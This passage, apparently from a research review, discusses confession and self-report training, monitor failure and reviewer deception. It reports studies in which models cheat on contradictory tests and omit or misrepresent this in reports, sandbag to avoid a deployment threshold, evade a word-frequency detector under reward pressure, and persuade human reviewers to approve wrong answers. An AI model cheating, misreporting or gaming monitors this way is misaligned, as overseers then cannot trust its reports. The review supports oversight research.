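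A related but more intrusive method is to have the model report misbehaviour while it is happening. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded without detection from 56% to 6%, a lower rate than outside monitors of similar capability achieved. Training on instructed misbehaviour also led the agents to report misbehaviour that nobody had instructed.

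### Which failures go unreported

The 4.4% is a share of all answers, so working out what fraction of misbehaviour went unreported also requires knowing how often the model misbehaved. If the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, it failed to confess in about 9% of those cases. If it broke one in a tenth of its answers, it failed to confess in 44% of those cases. A model that broke instructions in 1% of its answers and never confessed would have a rate of only 1%.

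Almost all of the missed cases that OpenAI examined involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but confessions are a poor guide to errors caused by missing knowledge, because a model won't confess to an error if it believes its answer is right.

Confession training also appeared to make results worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the missed cases the model admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Such a partial admission would be enough to flag the answer for inspection, but less useful for working out why the model failed.

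A confession also follows a fixed structure, and Barak and colleagues expect it to miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Monitoring the model's written reasoning may reveal some of these problems. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, monitors often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped.

The wording of the question can greatly affect what a model admits. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested confessions of 14 implanted quirks using three different questions, and confession rates varied greatly with both the quirk and the question. A control model with no implanted quirk also produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details largely dictated by the question. An evaluator therefore has to verify admissions, which uses up checks, and a weak checker may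 believe a false one.

### What models disclose without special training

The models in Ozer and Nti's experiment wrote ordinary reports to the user at the end of each task. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 attempts. The table covers the other five models. For half of their attempts, the instructions included a statement that a human auditor would review every file change.

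| Model | Attempts with cheating, of 120 | Cheating disclosed at least partly | Cheating where the reasoning considered detection | Cheating rate without and with the auditor note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 61% | 26% | 97%, 75% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 60% | 39% | 68%, 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 59% | 26% | 67%, 63% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 14% | 20% | 100%, 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 72% | 95%, 43% |

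The model that cheated most often disclosed it least. An evaluator who checked only the attempts with some disclosure would find 83 cases of cheating by Kimi K3 and 17 by Gemini 3.6 Flash, and might conclude that Kimi cheats five times as often. In fact Gemini cheated every time. (The figures for considering detection are minimums for GPT-5.6 and Gemini, which return only summaries of their reasoning.)

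A program that scans reports for admissions can miss many of them. Ozer and Nti's keyword search found 95 disclosures, while two model judges agreed on 259. Some reports used neutral terms such as "calibration expectation" for the special case and never mentioned that it broke the specification.

Much of the cheating may have come from unclear priorities, because the instructions also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When the researchers added guidance that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Clearer instructions may sometimes help more than a better rule for choosing which outputs to check.

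### When admissions change from one training run to the next

Even a model that reliably admits failures may stop doing so after retraining. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught small models to say when they had failed an arithmetic puzzle, then trained them with a reward based only on solving the puzzles. Across 20 runs of the same procedure with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

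Tiny differences were enough to cause this. Splitting the same batch of data differently changes only how the computer rounds its calculations, yet the resulting admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. In the most extreme of eight other tests, the researchers restarted training from one saved state and changed only the random samples that followed, and the admission rates ended between 11% and 88%.

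Suppose that, in the pool of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, the model admits 90 of the errors and also wrongly reports a problem in 2% of its correct outputs. It then makes 288 admissions, and checking 100 of them finds 31 errors on average, compared with eight for the earlier flag. If a retrained model makes just as many errors but admits only 26, and still wrongly reports problems at the same 2% rate, it makes 224 admissions, and 100 checks find 12 errors on average. The evaluator sees fewer admissions and fewer confirmed errors, so the model seems to have improved. The other 74 errors are among the 9,776 outputs with no admission, where 100 random checks would find none of them nearly half the time.

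Feng and colleagues trace the instability to behaviour the reward leaves unspecified. Use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when nothing determined its use. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests rewarding confessions directly, as OpenAI does, should make them steadier, though the experiment didn't test OpenAI's method.

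Another remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. This halved the spread in admission rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the model also solved fewer puzzles. Admission rates didn't vary widely in smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models.

### Penalising what the model reports

A developer who finds cheating through confessions will want to train it away. Under OpenAI's method, confessing doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. If the developer instead inspects the confessed answers and penalises the bad ones, training favours answers whose faults the model later fails to admit, even if the penalty applies only to the answer and the confession is still rewarded separately for honesty.

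*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporting behaviour in a separate add-on that is inactive while the model writes its answer. According to the paper, training the reporter therefore can't change the answers. But penalties based on the reports could still change them.

*hacktrace* (2026) shows how quickly a signal can fail once it becomes part of the reward. Qwen3-8B could earn reward by cheating on programming problems, and the researchers subtracted a detector's score from that reward. One detector, based on word frequencies, at first ranked a random cheating answer above a random honest one 96% of the time, but only 14% of the time by step 240. By then the cheating answers contained few comments, and 339 of 344 scored below the halfway mark. Cheating returned, reaching 46% of passing answers. A second detector, not used in training, still flagged 96% of the cheating.

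A penalty based on a self-report signal also did badly. In longer training it left about 51% cheating, compared with none when the penalty used the second detector. But the second detector did worse with half the penalty, so the ranking depends on the settings. An evaluator can protect against this kind of failure by reserving at least one signal for measurement and keeping it out of training.

### Reviewers who approve more wrong answers

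Training can also make errors harder to recognise in the outputs the evaluator selects. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on rewards that imitated human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs before and after this training.

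| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. A reviewer who caught 70% of the wrong programs before would catch 52% afterwards, however well the evaluator chose which programs to check. On the story questions, reviewers also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence, so a rule that sends only doubtful verdicts for a second opinion would miss those answers.

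A later re-analysis casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the original code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained, and that the reward model never saw the story at all. The target could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna's team switched to a newer model and gave both the target and the reward model the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy.

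The replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't include the human reviewers. When the missing text was restored but the newer model's other changes were kept, the size of the improvement showed how much the text mattered. The comparison with shortened stories was harder to interpret, because the newer model learned little there but didn't become less accurate either. The programming result has received less scrutiny, although the code also cut off about a third of those problems.

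In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defends leaving the story out of the reward model's input as a realistic model of reviewers who have no time to read long documents. This is a poor defence of the claim about standard training, since a competent developer would give the reward model the text it needs. But it does make the experiment relevant to weak checkers, because training can teach a model to persuade people instead of informing them when rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

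### Drift, recognition and deliberate steering

The worry that a model steers its checker could mean three different things. The model's outputs may drift unintentionally away from what reviewers notice. The model may detect when someone is checking it. Or it may deliberately influence which of its outputs the checker selects.

The clearest experimental example of drift is the word-frequency detector in *hacktrace*. Training rewarded cheating that the detector scored as innocent, and such cheating became common without the model having to plan it. Drift can also occur without a penalty aimed at a particular detector. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to have a particular character and then rewarded them for cheating on coding tasks. Compared with the original model, they cheated on tasks where cheating was harder for monitors to catch. An evaluator relying on those monitors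 would have underestimated the cheating, whatever caused the difference.

There is also some evidence of recognition. In 35% of the cheating cases that Ozer and Nti studied, the model considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 cheated less after reading that an auditor would review their changes, but the other three models in the table cheated about as often as before. These differences come from exploratory analyses. The planned test, which pooled the first five models, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

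A model responding to an explicit warning is also weaker evidence than a model recognising a disguised test. Ozer and Nti's pilot has one example closer to the latter, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had access to earlier conversations, asked whether the questions were connected to the researcher's paper on reward hacking. This single remark shows that a model can make the connection, but not how often models do.

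None of these experiments shows a model deliberately influencing which of its outputs get checked. Gemini 3.6 Flash comes closest. In 98 of its 120 cheating attempts, it recognised the conflict and then left it out of the report or misrepresented the code. But nothing in the instructions suggested that the report would determine which attempts someone checked. Thinking about detection is also poor evidence of an intention to hide, because Kimi K3 thought about it most often and still disclosed every case at least partly. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that researchers studying deception in models often read too much into behaviour, partly because they lack adequate tests of what causes it.

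A direct test would be to give one model a reason to hide certain failures and tell it how the checker chooses outputs. The checker would read the longest outputs in half of the trials and the shortest in the other half, with the same number of checks in each. A model that steers the checker away from its failures would put them in short outputs when the checker reads the longest, and in long outputs when it reads the shortest. Drift during earlier training couldn't explain this reversal, because the model would be the same in both halves.
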